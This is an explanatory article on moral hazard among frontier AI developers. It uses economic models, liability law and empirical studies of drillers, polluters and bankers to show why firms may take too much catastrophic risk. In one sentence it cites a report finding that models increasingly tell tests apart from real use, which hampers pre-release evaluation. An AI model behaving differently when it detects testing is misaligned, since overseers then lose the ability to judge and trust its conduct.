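# Moral hazard in AI development: private gains and shared catastrophe

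## The bet, and the terms that describe it

Moral hazard in AI development is the tendency of a company that builds advanced AI to take more risk than is good for society, because other people would bear most of the loss if things went wrong. "Developer" here means one of the few companies that build the most capable models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, or the people who control it. Developers earn money from their models, but many researchers and the heads of these three companies think advanced AI could kill a great many people, either because someone uses it to make weapons or because humans lose control of it. "Catastrophe" means a failure whose damage exceeds what any company could pay for, up to human extinction.

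*Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) makes the usual complaint that firms keep the private gains from building frontier models but do not account for the costs of catastrophic risk when deciding what to release. Whether that holds for a given developer depends on what it stands to gain or lose and how likely a catastrophe is. The reasoning is easiest to follow as a bet.

### Three versions of the bet

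Suppose a gambler puts $100 of her own money on red, at a roulette wheel that has only red and black numbers. She is equally likely to win or lose $100. The expected value of a bet is the sum of its possible results, each multiplied by its probability, and here it is zero. The bet may be foolish, but she bears any loss herself, so nobody else has much reason to object.

A bet becomes more attractive when someone else bears the loss. Rolnick (1990), in *The S&L crisis*, used roulette to explain why so many American savings and loan associations, lenders whose deposits the government insured, had collapsed at a possible cost to taxpayers of $200 billion. His imaginary banker has $200,000. She spends half of it on opening a bank, raises $1 million in insured deposits and bets the bank's entire $1.1 million on black. She bets her other $100,000 on red. If red comes up, the bank loses everything,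 but her private bet pays $200,000, so she is back where she started. The government's deposit insurer repays the depositors and loses $1 million. If black comes up, the bank has $2.2 million and owes depositors $1 million, leaving the banker with $1.2 million. Ignoring interest, the bet has an expected value of plus $500,000 for the banker and minus $500,000 for the insurer. The wheel creates no wealth, so the banker's expected gain comes entirely from the insurer.

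People in finance know this arrangement as "heads I win, tails you lose". An opinion piece in the Los Angeles Times (1989) changed this to "heads I win, tails the government insurers lose", and blamed an insurance fee set at a flat percentage of deposits, whatever the lender did with the money. Another Los Angeles Times column from that year, *S&L Regulatory System Still Flawed*, added that the gamble is one-sided only when the lender is insolvent or has very little net worth, since owners with real money in the business would lose that first. Rolnick was less sure that owners' capital would help. The banker in his example has a respectable 9.1% of capital in her bank and escapes the loss by betting against it privately.

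In the remaining version, everyone bears the loss, including the gambler. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines a taxi driver who offers to jump an opening drawbridge. The jump would save five minutes and carry a 1% chance of killing everybody in the car. Unlike the banker, the driver would die too. Häggström compares this offer with OpenAI's decision to release the then-upcoming GPT-5 and judges the company's decision to be worse, because nobody has a reliable estimate of the probability of catastrophe from AI, billions of lives are at stake instead of four, and the driver at least asks his passengers. Economists have begun to model bets of this kind. In Polborn (2025), *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, an unsafe activity threatens the survival of all the players once it passes an unknown threshold.

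A developer can face either of the last two situations. If criminals used its model to do damage many times the company's worth, the company would go bankrupt and the victims would bear the remaining losses, much as with Rolnick's insurer. If the model escaped control and killed everyone, the developer's own people would die too, as in the taxi example.

### External harm and moral hazard

External harm, which economists call a negative externality, is harm that a decision causes to people who are not party to it or its contracts. The standard example is a factory that pollutes a river from which a city downstream takes its water. The factory's owners decide how much to discharge, and the pollution affects the city's residents, who have no dealings with them.

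Moral hazard began as a narrower idea in insurance. A homeowner without fire insurance has good reason to buy a smoke alarm, because she would have to pay for any fire damage herself. Once an insurer covers the fire, she still pays the full cost of precautions but gets only part of the benefit, so she takes too few. Parra and Winter (2023), in *Optimal Insurance Contracts under Moral Hazard*, report that the phrase became common in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, as private and social insurance spread through Europe and the United States. The word "moral" may come partly from eighteenth-century mathematics, where it meant "subjective", but the evidence is thin, since Kenneth Arrow, who brought the phrase into economic theory in 1963, cited the insurance literature.

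Arrow had asked why markets did not offer people complete insurance against medical costs. Penn LDI's *The Economics of Moral Hazard*, a short history from a health economics institute, recounts Mark Pauly's 1968 reply that complete insurance might not be desirable, because people seek more care when others share the bill. Pauly insisted that this was a result "not of moral perfidy, but of rational economic behavior", and Arrow accepted the point about insurance. Likewise, saying that an AI developer faces moral hazard describes its incentives. Its managers need not be greedy or dishonest, since a decent person in the same position would feel the same pull.

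Holmstrom (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, traces the problem to what economists now call hidden action, where one side's actions "cannot be observed and hence contracted upon". If an insurer could watch everything the homeowner did, it could write the precautions into the policy, penalise any lapse and safely cover the whole loss. Since it cannot, the homeowner has to keep some of the risk as a reason to be careful, which is why policies have deductibles. Holmstrom gives the example of a repairman whose effort affects how long a machine runs before it breaks down. The best contract gets one unit of effort if the owner can see the effort, but half a unit if the owner sees only how long the machine lasted. He also proves that any additional information about the hidden action, however imperfect, can make both sides better off.

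### Insurance without a contract

It is unclear whether the term "moral hazard" fits AI developers, because a developer has no contract with most of the people a catastrophe would hurt, whereas a homeowner has one with her insurer.

Parra and Winter distinguish moral hazard from other external harms by the existence of a contract, so on a strict reading the risk that AI developers impose on the public is not moral hazard. But they call this boundary "tenuous". If one follows Thomas Hobbes and regards law and custom as a contract among all members of society, then every external harm is a gap in that contract and counts as moral hazard. The term would then cover litter and loud music, and would no longer distinguish one kind of external harm from another. Writers on AI use both "externality" and "moral hazard". *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* lists catastrophic risk among the externalities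 of AI, whereas *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, uses "classic moral hazard" for cases where harms fall on users and the wider community while competition discourages precaution.

A better reason for keeping the insurance term comes from company law. Under limited liability, a company's owners can lose what they invested and no more. *Limited Liability and the Corporation* (Easterbrook and Fischel, 1985) gives the example of a person who pays $100 for stock and risks only that $100. If the company's debts exceed its assets, somebody else has to absorb the rest. Banks and bondholders expect this, so they charge more interest or write limits on risky conduct into the loan, and the company pays in advance for the risk it puts on them. Accident victims have no chance to negotiate, and nobody compensates them beforehand. Easterbrook and Fischel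 concede this, though they defend limited liability and argue that its critics exaggerate the harm. They also observe that the incentive to take too much risk would survive without the rule, because it exists wherever a person or firm has too few assets to cover the damage it might do.

The public, then, is in effect an unpaid insurer. It covers all the damage beyond what the developer can afford, but it sets no conditions, cannot cancel the policy and does not collect even the flat fee that the savings and loans paid. It also sees little of what it is insuring. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that most efforts to manage the risks of AI were still voluntary, and that only a few jurisdictions had started to turn some practices into law. It found too that testing models before release had become harder, because models more often distinguished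 a test from real use. Outsiders therefore have great difficulty judging how careful a developer has been, which is a severe form of the problem Holmstrom described.

The comparison with insurance has limits. An insurer reimburses the victim, but in an AI catastrophe the public is the victim, and after an extinction nobody is left to reimburse. The effect is also hard to measure. A researcher can check whether a homeowner grows careless after buying a policy by comparing her conduct before and after, but a developer has had free cover since the day it opened. The term is still reasonable. Moral hazard here means taking more risk because someone else bears part of the loss and cannot fully observe or control the choice. External harm is the loss that falls on outsiders.

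### The base model

A few symbols can show when a developer has reason to take a bet that is bad overall. Let *p* be the probability that going ahead with a new model ends in catastrophe. If there is no catastrophe, the total benefit to everyone is *B*, of which the developer receives *V*. If there is one, the total loss is *D*, and the developer bears a fraction *k* of it, called the loss share. Holding back is worth zero to everyone.

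With probability 1 − *p* the developer gains *V*, and with probability *p* it loses *kD*. It goes ahead if

(1 − *p*)*V* > *pkD*

Society as a whole should want it to go ahead if

(1 − *p*)*B* > *pD*

Solving each inequality for *p* gives a cutoff risk, the highest probability of catastrophe at which going ahead still looks worthwhile:

developer's cutoff = *V* / (*V* + *kD*)

society's cutoff = *B* / (*B* + *D*)

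The developer is too willing when its own cutoff is the higher one. Multiplying out *V*/(*V* + *kD*) > *B*/(*B* + *D*) gives *VB* + *VD* > *VB* + *kBD*. The term *VB* cancels, *D* divides out, and what remains is

*V*/*B* > *k*

The left side is the gain share, the fraction of the total benefit that goes to the developer. So a developer accepts too much risk exactly when its gain share exceeds its loss share. A company that keeps only 5% of the benefits will still accept too much risk if it bears 1% of the losses.

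Take *B* = 100, *V* = 5 and *D* = 1000, in any unit. The numbers are only illustrative. The developer's gain share is 5%, and the result depends on the loss share:

| Loss share *k* | Developer's own loss *kD* | Developer's cutoff | Society's cutoff | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1 | 83% | 9% | developer too willing |
| 0.05 | 50 | 9% | 9% | cutoffs agree |
| 0.1 | 100 | 5% | 9% | developer too cautious |

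With a loss share of 0.001, the developer would accept any risk up to 83%. At a risk of 20%, it expects to gain 3.8, while society as a whole expects to lose 120. With a loss share of 0.1, the developer is too cautious instead. At a risk of 6%, it expects to lose 1.3 and stays out, although society would expect to gain 34. In both cases, the developer's interests conflict with society's only when the risk lies between their two cutoffs. At a risk of 2%, both expect to gain from going ahead.

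The closest published model to this one is in *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026), which concerns firms that deploy AI and may suffer a security breach. A breach costs the firm *L* and outsiders a further *e* times *L*, so the firm's loss share is 1/(1 + *e*). The firm never deploys less than is socially best, because social welfare in that model is the firm's profit minus the outsiders' losses. In effect, the firm has a gain share of 1, which its loss share cannot exceed. If customers and bystanders keep some of the benefit, the firm can also be too cautious.

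The developer also decides how much to spend on making a catastrophe less likely, and here it always errs toward spending too little. Its expected payoff is *V* − *p*(*V* + *kD*), so lowering *p* by one percentage point is worth 0.01 × (*V* + *kD*) to it. Society gains 0.01 × (*B* + *D*), which is 11 in the example. The developer gains 0.06 when its loss share is 0.001, and 1.05 when its loss share is 0.1. A developer can thus be too timid about launching a model and still spend too little on its safety. Even when its shares of the gain and the loss match, so that its cutoff for launching agrees with society's, the developer gains only 0.55 from the improvement, a twentieth of what society gains.

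The model is crude. It takes *p* as known and the same for everyone, and it adds up money and lives on one scale. Häggström notes that a one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, but he does not treat that figure as decisive, because decision theorists dispute whether multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous losses is sound. Some people instead name a cutoff directly. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson calls his the "Faust parameter" and sets it at 2%, meaning that he would not halt AI development for a risk of extinction below that. In the model's terms, a social cutoff of 2% means that the loss is 49 times as large as the benefit. Häggström warns against applying such a figure to each release separately. With a 2% risk each time, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 releases.

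The model also has only one developer. According to *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), when there are two, each may ignore the other's ruin, whereas a social planner would count the ruin of both.

The loss share, *k*, depends first on the law and on what a company can pay. If the most it can lose is fixed, *k* shrinks as *D* grows. The gain share depends on how much of the benefit customers and everyone else keep. A developer acts on its own estimate of *p*, which may be too low even if it is sincere.

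## Liability that stops at what a firm can pay

Courts can raise a developer's loss share by making it pay for the harm it causes, but they cannot collect more than it has. Lawyers call a person or company judgment-proof if it cannot pay the full damages it owes. A hotel owner may be judgment-proof after a deadly fire, as may a large company after selling a drug with severe side effects. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, worked out how being judgment-proof changes people's behaviour before an accident.

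### Care and the limit of assets

In Shavell's model, an injurer's activity may hurt other people, and the injurer can make an accident less likely by taking care. Let *x* be the cost of that care, *p*(*x*) the probability of an accident, *D* the harm if one happens, and *y* the injurer's assets, which are smaller than *D*. Each extra dollar of care lowers the probability, but by less than the one before.

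Society bears the cost of the care plus the expected harm:

*x* + *p*(*x*)*D*

The sum of spending on care and expected harm is lowest where one more dollar of care prevents exactly one dollar of expected harm. Shavell calls this the efficient level of care.

Now suppose the injurer faces strict liability, so that it has to pay for the harm it causes even if it was careful. It can lose at most *y*. If it is risk-neutral, meaning that it looks only at averages, it chooses the care that minimises

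*x* + *p*(*x*)*y*

At the efficient level of care, the last dollar spent saves society a dollar but saves this injurer only *y*/*D* of a dollar, so the injurer spends less than the efficient amount. The smaller its assets, the less it spends, and an injurer with very few assets takes no care.

In Shavell's example, an injurer with $30,000 in assets might cause $100,000 of harm. He treats a liability of $100,000 as he would one of $30,000, because either would take everything he has. Halving the chance of an accident, from 10% to 5%, would cost him effort equivalent to $2,000 and prevent $5,000 of expected harm, so society would want him to do it. But it would save him only 5% of $30,000, or $1,500, so he does not make the effort. He would do so only if he had more than $40,000.

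The same reasoning applies to the decision to take up a dangerous activity. Shavell imagines an electricity company with $100 million in assets that is thinking of building a nuclear plant. An accident could cost billions, but the company may build the plant anyway because it cannot lose more than its $100 million. An AI developer faces similar decisions about how much to spend on safety and whether to launch a model.

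### Strict liability and negligence

Under a negligence rule, an injurer pays only if they took less care than the law requires, and Shavell assumes that courts require the efficient level. If the man with $30,000 skips the precaution, he still has a 10% chance of losing everything, an average loss of $3,000. But if he takes it, he now owes nothing even when he causes an accident, which will still happen 5% of the time. He therefore takes the precaution, since it requires only $2,000 worth of effort.

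| Injurer's assets | Saved by the precaution, strict liability | Saved by the precaution, negligence | Takes the $2,000 precaution? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | $500 | $1,000 | under neither rule |
| $30,000 | $1,500 | $3,000 | only under negligence |
| $50,000 | $2,500 | $5,000 | under both rules |

When injurers can't pay for all the harm they might cause, negligence works better than strict liability, because taking due care removes liability altogether under negligence but only makes paying less likely under strict liability. Under negligence, injurers therefore take efficient care even when their assets are well below the harm, though the poorest take too little under either rule.

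Under a negligence rule, though, an injurer who meets the legal standard pays nothing for the accidents that still happen, so he may engage in the activity too often even if he could afford to pay for them. In the base model, the law would give a developer that had met the standard a loss share of zero, and so a cutoff risk of 100%. The developer would launch its AI model whatever risk remained, unless a court treated the launch itself as careless. Courts would also have to know which precautions the developer should have taken, and find out afterwards whether it took them.

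### Why such firms buy too little insurance

Insurance could in principle cover the gap between what a firm has and the harm it might do, but the firm has little reason to buy it. If the man with $30,000 has a 10% risk of causing $100,000 in harm, a fair premium for full cover is $10,000. Of that, $7,000 pays for the $70,000 he would never have had to pay himself, so it benefits only his victims.

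Shavell proves that a risk-neutral injurer in this position never buys insurance. A risk-averse injurer, who would pay to avoid uncertainty, buys it only if his assets exceed a certain level. Under negligence, nobody in the model buys insurance, because it is cheaper to be careful and owe nothing. Voluntary insurance is therefore scarcest where the uncovered harm is largest, which is one reason for the proposals, discussed under remedies, to make it compulsory.

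### Exceptions to the rule

Judgment-proof injurers, who cannot pay in full for the harm they cause, do not always take too little care. Friehe (2007), in *A note on judgment proofness and risk aversion*, showed that under strict liability some risk-averse injurers who are judgment-proof spend more on care than some who can pay in full. A person with $95,000 who might cause $100,000 of harm could lose his life's savings, while a multimillionaire would lose only a small share of his wealth. How far this applies to an AI company depends on who makes the decisions. A founder who sees the company as a life's work may fear its ruin, whereas a shareholder with small stakes in hundreds of companies has much less reason to.

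It also matters whether injurers take care through effort, as Shavell assumed, or by spending money. Miceli and Segerson (2002), in *A Note on Optimal Care by Wealth-Constrained Injurers*, concluded that injurers with little wealth may take too much or too little care when it costs money. Friehe and Tabbach, in *Judgment Proofness and the Choice between Monetary and Nonmonetary Care*, found that spending can exceed the efficient level under both liability rules, and that giving injurers more assets can raise the total cost to society. This is because victims cannot claim money that the injurer has already spent. If a firm has probability *p* of being bankrupted by an accident, a dollar spent on safety costs its owners only 1 − *p* dollars in expectation.

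This discount is tiny for rare catastrophes. At a risk of 1%, the owners save one cent on each dollar of safety spending, which is far too little to offset the weaker incentive from bearing only a tenth of the loss.

### Keeping assets away from victims

Shavell takes the injurer's assets as given, but firms have some control over which assets victims can reach. Che and Spier (2008), in *Strategic Judgment Proofing*, describe how New York taxi owners shielded their assets in the 1990s, when accidents involving taxis and hired cars rose by 41%. Many injured pedestrians won in court but could not collect. A taxi owner's main asset was the medallion, a licence worth about $275,000, and owners often borrowed so much against it that little of its value was left for victims. Owners of large fleets also split them into many small companies with two or three medallions each.

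Che and Spier illustrate the effect with an entrepreneur who borrows $300 to buy a medallion. The medallion keeps its value and brings in another $200, but the business has a 10% chance of causing $1,000 of harm. If the lender has first claim on the medallion, the victims of an accident get only $200, instead of the $500 they would get if they were paid first. On average, putting the lender first gives victims $20 instead of $50 and the entrepreneur $180 instead of $150, so his $30 gain comes from the victims.

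If victims were paid before the lender, the lender would charge interest to cover the risk, which would leave the entrepreneur with only $167 to lose instead of $200. Suppose he could cut the risk from 20% to 10% with $18 worth of effort. This would save him $20 if the lender were paid first, so he would do it, but only $16.70 if victims were paid first, so he would not. For a given amount of borrowing, then, a loan that shields assets from victims makes him more careful. But he will want to borrow more. He can pledge the $200 as well and spend the cash, which leaves him with nothing to lose and no reason to be careful.

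Selling the hazard to a poorer firm has a similar effect. Owners of oil and gas wells are supposed to seal them at the end of their lives, typically at a cost of $20,000 to $180,000 per well. In *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman studied transfers of wells using records from four American states. According to *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells* (2026), a summary by the economics research organisation NBER, idle wells that had changed hands were 5 percentage points less likely to have been sealed five years later than wells that had not. Wells that ended up with small firms were especially likely to stay unsealed. Some of these sales probably had an innocent motive, since a small firm with low costs can keep a poor well running for longer.

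An AI developer could reduce what victims can collect from it by borrowing against its data centres or putting its riskiest product into a subsidiary with little money. Researchers disagree about how often companies reorganise for this purpose. Che and Spier cite a 1990 study by Ringleb and Wiggins, which attributed a 20% increase in the number of small American corporations between 1967 and 1980 to large companies handing off risky work. They also cite a 2002 study by Brooks, which found that oil companies responded to greater liability by bringing more of their operations in-house.

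### A $5 trillion harm and a $500 billion developer

Suppose a developer is worth $500 billion and one of its models has a 1% chance of causing $5 trillion of harm. A precaution that costs $10 billion would cut that chance to 0.5%. The precaution is worth $25 billion to society (0.5% of $5 trillion) but only $2.5 billion to the developer under strict liability (0.5% of $500 billion). If the developer took it, society would gain a net $15 billion and the developer would lose $7.5 billion. A negligence rule would strengthen the developer's incentive, since taking the precaution would free it from the whole 1% risk of ruin, but that is worth only $5 billion to the developer, which is still less than the precaution costs.

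The precaution would be worth $2.5 billion to the developer whether the harm were $500 billion or $50 trillion, but its value to society would rise from $2.5 billion to $250 billion. Liability therefore gives the developer as much reason to prevent an accident it could barely pay for as one a hundred times worse. A developer that followed these incentives would spend its safety budget on preventing moderate accidents, which are likely to be more common and easier to prevent.

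Even $2.5 billion is probably too high. A young technology company's market value consists largely of the profits investors expect in the future. After a disaster, customers might leave and a government might close the company, so much of the $500 billion could vanish before anyone sued. The owners would fear that loss even without liability, so the threat of damages adds only the possible loss of whatever value remained. Victims would share the company's cash, buildings and chips, and whatever a buyer would pay for its models.

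Some developers have richer owners. Google DeepMind, for example, belongs to Alphabet, which has much more to lose than a company that makes only AI. But the parent's wealth helps only if it has to pay, and courts often protect parent companies from their subsidiaries' debts, just as they protect ordinary shareholders.

A developer's expected liability for extinction is zero however rich it is, because nobody would be left to sue, rule on the case or collect damages. The same is true of any catastrophe bad enough to destroy the courts and the banks. More assets or more insurance would improve the developer's incentives to prevent a $5 trillion accident, but not to prevent extinction. If half of a 1% risk of catastrophe is a risk of extinction, a precaution that removes exactly that half does not reduce the developer's expected liability. Its managers may still be afraid to die, which would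 give them a reason to take the precaution that is independent of liability.

### What happened when liability changed

To test Shavell's prediction, researchers have looked for natural experiments, in which a change in the law affected some firms but not similar ones. Comparing rich firms with poor ones is not enough, because they differ in many other ways. Three of the natural experiments are particularly close to the model.

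Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, studied oil and gas producers in Texas. About 40% of them had annual revenue below $86,000, and some went out of business without sealing their wells. Boomhower roughly estimates the average damage from one such orphan well at about $120,000, mostly because of a small chance that it pollutes groundwater. In June 2001, Texas passed a law requiring every producer to buy a bond, which works like insurance against the producer's failure to clean up. Each firm had to comply when it next renewed its annual licence, between March 2002 and February 2003. The regulator had assigned the renewal months, so Boomhower could compare firms already subject to the rule with firms not yet subject to it.

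Boomhower's *Online Appendix for "Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow"* reports that orphan wells per site left by departing firms fell by 65%, violations of water-protection rules by 25%, and blowouts, in which a well releases oil or gas uncontrollably, by 69%. The American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019), a summary of the study, adds that violations fell among small drillers but hardly changed among large ones, as the theory predicts.

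Both of Shavell's distortions seem to have been present. Some small firms became more careful, while others, including those with the worst records, left the industry. About 15% of all producers left in the year the rule took effect, up from 9% the year before. Among the smallest fifth, 28% left that year. Output from the smaller firms fell by about 5%. Most of the lost output moved to larger companies with better records, though some high-cost production that may not have been worth its social cost disappeared.

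The pollution results are less certain than the rest. Boomhower could use the staggered renewal dates to study production, but the figures for orphan wells, violations and blowouts compare the years before and after the law, so they could also reflect other changes in Texas at the time. When Boomhower used neighbouring Louisiana as a comparison, the fall in blowouts shrank from 69% to 51%, which is still large. Half of the blowout records also lack the permit number needed to link them reliably to a firm.

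Akey and Appel (2021), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, studied a change in the opposite direction. The American Superfund law of 1980 makes polluters pay to clean up toxic sites, at an average cost of $43 million. A company can go bankrupt first, as the chemical company Lyondell did when it faced a claim of $4.8 billion, and the government then recovers only a fraction. If the polluter is a subsidiary, its parent may have to pay. Until 1998, courts in some parts of the United States held parents liable if they controlled the subsidiary or could have done so. Elsewhere it was already hard to hold parents liable. That year, in *United States v. Bestfoods*, the Supreme Court adopted a narrow rule nationwide: a parent usually pays only if it ran the polluting site itself or abused the corporate form.

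About half of the plants in the study were in places where the ruling gave parent companies new protection. Over the next five years, those plants released 5% to 9% more toxic waste into the ground than the others. For plants with publicly traded parents, the increase was about 17%. Plants without a parent company, which the ruling did not affect, showed no change. Akey and Appel also found no clear change in output or employment, so the protected plants were not simply producing more. These plants did make fewer improvements to their production processes. The 2020 version of the paper puts the drop in improvements at 15% to 17% in its introduction and at 16% to 35% in its results. The extra pollution came from subsidiaries with poor credit scores, which fits the theory, because a parent needs protection only if its subsidiary cannot pay.

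These percentages are rough. About 85% of the observations, each covering one chemical at one plant in one year, record no ground pollution. Plants report their own emissions, although the government can punish false reports. Other regulations still restricted how operating plants disposed of waste, so the study measures what happened when one of several legal pressures weakened.

The remaining experiment, in *For Richer, for Poorer* (Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran, 2018), concerns individual managers, the presidents of New England banks between 1867 and 1880. They often owned a large block of their bank's shares, and shareholders then had "double liability", which meant that if the bank failed, they lost their investment and could have to pay the same amount again. Creditors could also take property that a banker's wife had brought into the marriage, unless the couple had married after their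 state passed a law protecting it. A banker's wedding date therefore affected how much of his household's wealth was at risk.

One of the bankers was Elijah Drew, who started the Eleventh Ward Bank in Boston in 1872. He had remarried after the law changed, and his wife inherited $250,000. Drew ran the bank recklessly and lent heavily against property speculation in Texas. When the bank collapsed in 1877, the regulator had a claim of $140,000 against him and recovered nothing, while his wife kept her fortune.

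Drew was an extreme case of a wider pattern. Banks whose presidents had this protection held about 7% more loans and securities for each dollar of capital before the financial crisis of 1873. They were also slower to write off bad loans and made more loans that broke the rules. By 1877 they had lost an extra 5% of their 1873 capital, and their deposits had fallen by an extra 13%. The effects were strongest where the wife's family was richer than her husband's.

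The protected bankers were also ten years younger on average, and 45% of them had remarried, compared with 11% of the rest. The results held after Koudijs and colleagues adjusted for age, age at first marriage and location. When they compared the same bank under successive presidents, the effect on borrowing was smaller and statistically weaker, but they had only 142 changes of president to study.

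More risk might have been good for the economy if the earlier bankers had been too timid. The researchers checked whether manufacturers near protected bankers were more likely to invest in steam power, and found no difference. In *Should Bankers Be Forced to Put Some Skin in the Game* (Waikar, 2018), a Stanford article on the study, Koudijs nonetheless says it is unclear how much liability is right, and mentions the argument that too much would discourage healthy risk-taking.

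### Where researchers found little effect

The evidence is more mixed for companies whose losses would fall on lenders. Koudijs and colleagues list three studies that found managers and shareholders successfully shifting risk to creditors and four that found no sign of it, so owners with little to lose do not always take more risk. These studies are a weaker test of Shavell's theory than the experiments above, because lenders, unlike accident victims, can protect themselves in advance.

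Nuclear power looks like the best comparison for AI, because its worst accidents are rare and enormous and American law caps what the industry has to pay for them. According to the reference publisher EBSCO, the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 requires each plant to carry $500 million of insurance. If an accident costs more, every reactor in the country contributes up to about $158 million. With 95 reactors, the total is roughly $15.5 billion, including the insurance. Past that point, liability gives the operator no further reason to stop an accident from getting worse.

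It is hard to tell whether the cap has made reactors less safe. It covers every commercial reactor in the United States, so there are no uncapped American plants for comparison. *Subsidy To Nuclear Power Through Price‐Anderson Liability Limit* (1990) treats the cap as a subsidy to the industry and leaves open whether operators took less care. Close supervision by safety inspectors might also hide any effect the cap would have had on its own. The lack of a measured effect is therefore weak evidence that the cap is harmless.

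Capping liability could do some good. A 2002 article from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, explains that one distortion can offset another or add to it. In the base model, a developer with a small share of the gains can be too cautious about launching a useful AI model, and a cap would make it bolder. But the cap would also weaken its incentive to spend on safety, which is already too weak.

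### How far the results apply to AI

In Texas, firms took more care when they had to insure, and in the other two cases people took less care when the law protected them. Two details make these findings more relevant to AI. First, a Superfund cleanup can take decades, yet plants started polluting more within five years of the ruling, so managers evidently respond even to distant and uncertain liabilities. Second, the New England bankers had no deposit insurance, so their depositors had good reason to watch them, but the protected bankers still took more risk.

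The size of the effect is harder to apply to AI. Plants increased their pollution by 5% to 9%, which is far from reckless. The changes in Texas were much larger, and they came from firms that could not afford the damage they might do. Relative to a $5 trillion harm, a developer worth $500 billion is more like one of the small drillers. That suggests a larger effect for AI, though nobody has observed how a company of that size behaves when the possible harm is ten times its worth.

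Akey and Appel found that plants with publicly traded parents increased their pollution the most. This gives little support to the idea that public attention might restrain a famous company more than a small, little-known driller. Some of the parent companies paid their executives in ways that reward risk, which may explain part of the difference.

The harms in these studies were also common enough to count. Before the Texas law took full effect, departing firms abandoned about 16 wells a month, so insurers could use a driller's record to set a price. No developer has yet caused a catastrophe, so an insurer would have little data for setting one. The developer would also find it hard to tell which precautions were worth paying for. Drillers knew how to seal a well and roughly what it would cost, so when the law gave them a reason to do it, they could hire a crew. There is no equivalent procedure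 for making an advanced AI model safe, so even a developer that faced the full cost of a catastrophe could spend a great deal and still fail to make its model safe.

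## Pay and financing that reward risk

The way a company pays its people and raises money can lead it to take too much risk, even if it could never injure a stranger. The people who run it often hold financial claims that rise with its gains but cannot fall below zero, so others bear any loss past that point. Those others are lenders, clients or other shareholders, who, unlike accident victims, chose to deal with the company.

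### Why a one-sided payoff favours risk

Suppose a firm owes its lenders 90 and has to choose between two projects. The safe one yields 100 for certain, so the owners keep 10 after repaying the debt. The gamble yields either 130 or 40, with equal chances. It yields only 85 on average, but the owners do better with it because they keep 40 if it succeeds and get nothing if it fails, for an average of 20. The lenders' average falls from 90 to 65, so the owners and lenders together lose 15 on average.

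The owners need no taste for risk to prefer the gamble, because they are only comparing averages. A wider spread of results raises their average even when it does nothing for the firm's, as it does in these projects, which are all worth 100 on average:

| Possible results, equally likely | Owners' average | Lenders' average |
|---|---|---|
| 100 for certain | 10 | 90 |
| 110 or 90 | 10 | 90 |
| 130 or 70 | 20 | 80 |
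| 160 or 40 | 35 | 65 |

The owners gain nothing from a spread of 90 to 110, since even the bad result covers the debt. They gain only when the bad result leaves the lenders with losses, and beyond that point they do not care how large those losses are. They would be as happy with 130 or zero as with 130 or 40.

Economists call this risk-shifting. In the classic account, Jensen and Meckling (1976) asked why nobody runs a large company with $10,000 of their own money and $100 million of loans. They answered that such an owner would go for long shots, like someone playing poker with money borrowed at fixed interest who could lose only a tiny stake of their own. They also treated shares in an indebted company as a call option, which is a right to buy something later at a fixed price. Shareholders can in effect buy the company back from its lenders by repaying the debt, which they will do only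 if the company is worth more than they owe. A call option gains value when the asset it covers becomes more volatile. An employee's stock option works the same way, with its exercise price in place of the debt.

### What lenders can and cannot correct

If lenders expect the firm to gamble, they will lend only 65 against its promise to repay 90. The owners then have 65 in cash and shares worth 20, a total of 85, whereas they would have had 100 if the lenders had trusted them to choose the safe project. Jensen and Meckling concluded that the owners bear the loss of value that the gamble causes. The owners therefore have a reason to restrict themselves, for example by accepting audits or limits on dividends and further borrowing. Such terms never rule out every risky choice, because lenders would almost have to manage the company to do that.

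This correction does much less for the public, because the public doesn't set loan terms. Lenders who restrain a developer to protect their loan may protect other people too, but if a failure wipes out the loan, they lose the same amount whether or not it also kills a million people.

Debt can also discourage precautions. Jensen and Meckling cite work by Myers from 1975 on indebted companies that refuse worthwhile investments because the benefit would go to their lenders. Suppose the owners in the example have already taken the gamble and could now spend 10 of their own money on a safeguard that raises the bad result from 40 to 80. The safeguard is worth 20 on average, but the lenders would receive all of that gain, so the owners would not buy it. An indebted AI developer would have the same reason to neglect safety work that only limits the damage from a failure big enough to bankrupt it.

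### Gambling for resurrection

The temptation is strongest when a firm is close to failure. A bet that adds 40 to a firm's assets or removes 60, with equal chances, loses 10 on average. A firm with assets of 200 and debts of 90 turns it down, because the owners' 110 would become either 150 or 50, which averages 100. A firm with assets of 80 and the same debts accepts it. Its owners would get nothing if the firm closed today or if the bet failed, but they would get 30 if the bet succeeded, so the bet is worth 15 to them.

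Economists call this "gambling for resurrection". The usual example is the insolvent savings and loans from the start of the insurance comparison. Similarly, in a laboratory game described later under racing, players who had fallen behind turned to unsafe choices. Still, many struggling firms do not gamble. Their managers may want to protect their reputations, and lenders often intervene once a borrower weakens. This may partly explain why studies of risk-shifting to creditors have had mixed results.

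### Bonuses in the laboratory

Experiments can test whether people behave this way with other people's money. Füllbrunn and Luhan (2019), in *Responsibility and Limited Liability in Decision Making for Others*, asked participants, mostly undergraduates, to act as money managers for six clients and choose how much of each client's €9 to invest. The client had a two-thirds chance of losing the investment and otherwise got it back plus two and a half times the amount, so each euro invested earned about 17 cents on average. Everyone made the manager's decision, and a random draw later picked the one person in each group of seven whose decision counted.

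| What the manager receives | Participants | Average invested, out of €9 | Client's expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, whatever happens | 140 | €3.87 | €9.65 |
| The same result as each client | 140 | €3.92 | €9.65 |
| 5% of clients' gains, no share of losses | 105 | €6.85 | €9.86 |
| 50% of clients' gains, no share of losses | 49 | €6.03 | €7.49 |

When the same 140 people invested for themselves, they put in €4.53, so without a bonus they were more careful with other people's money than with their own. The 5% bonus raised the amount they invested for others by 77%, even though a manager who invested everything would have earned only €2.25 on average. Without a bonus, people who described themselves as cautious invested about a euro less than self-described risk-takers, but with it the two groups invested almost the same amount, €6.80 and €6.85.

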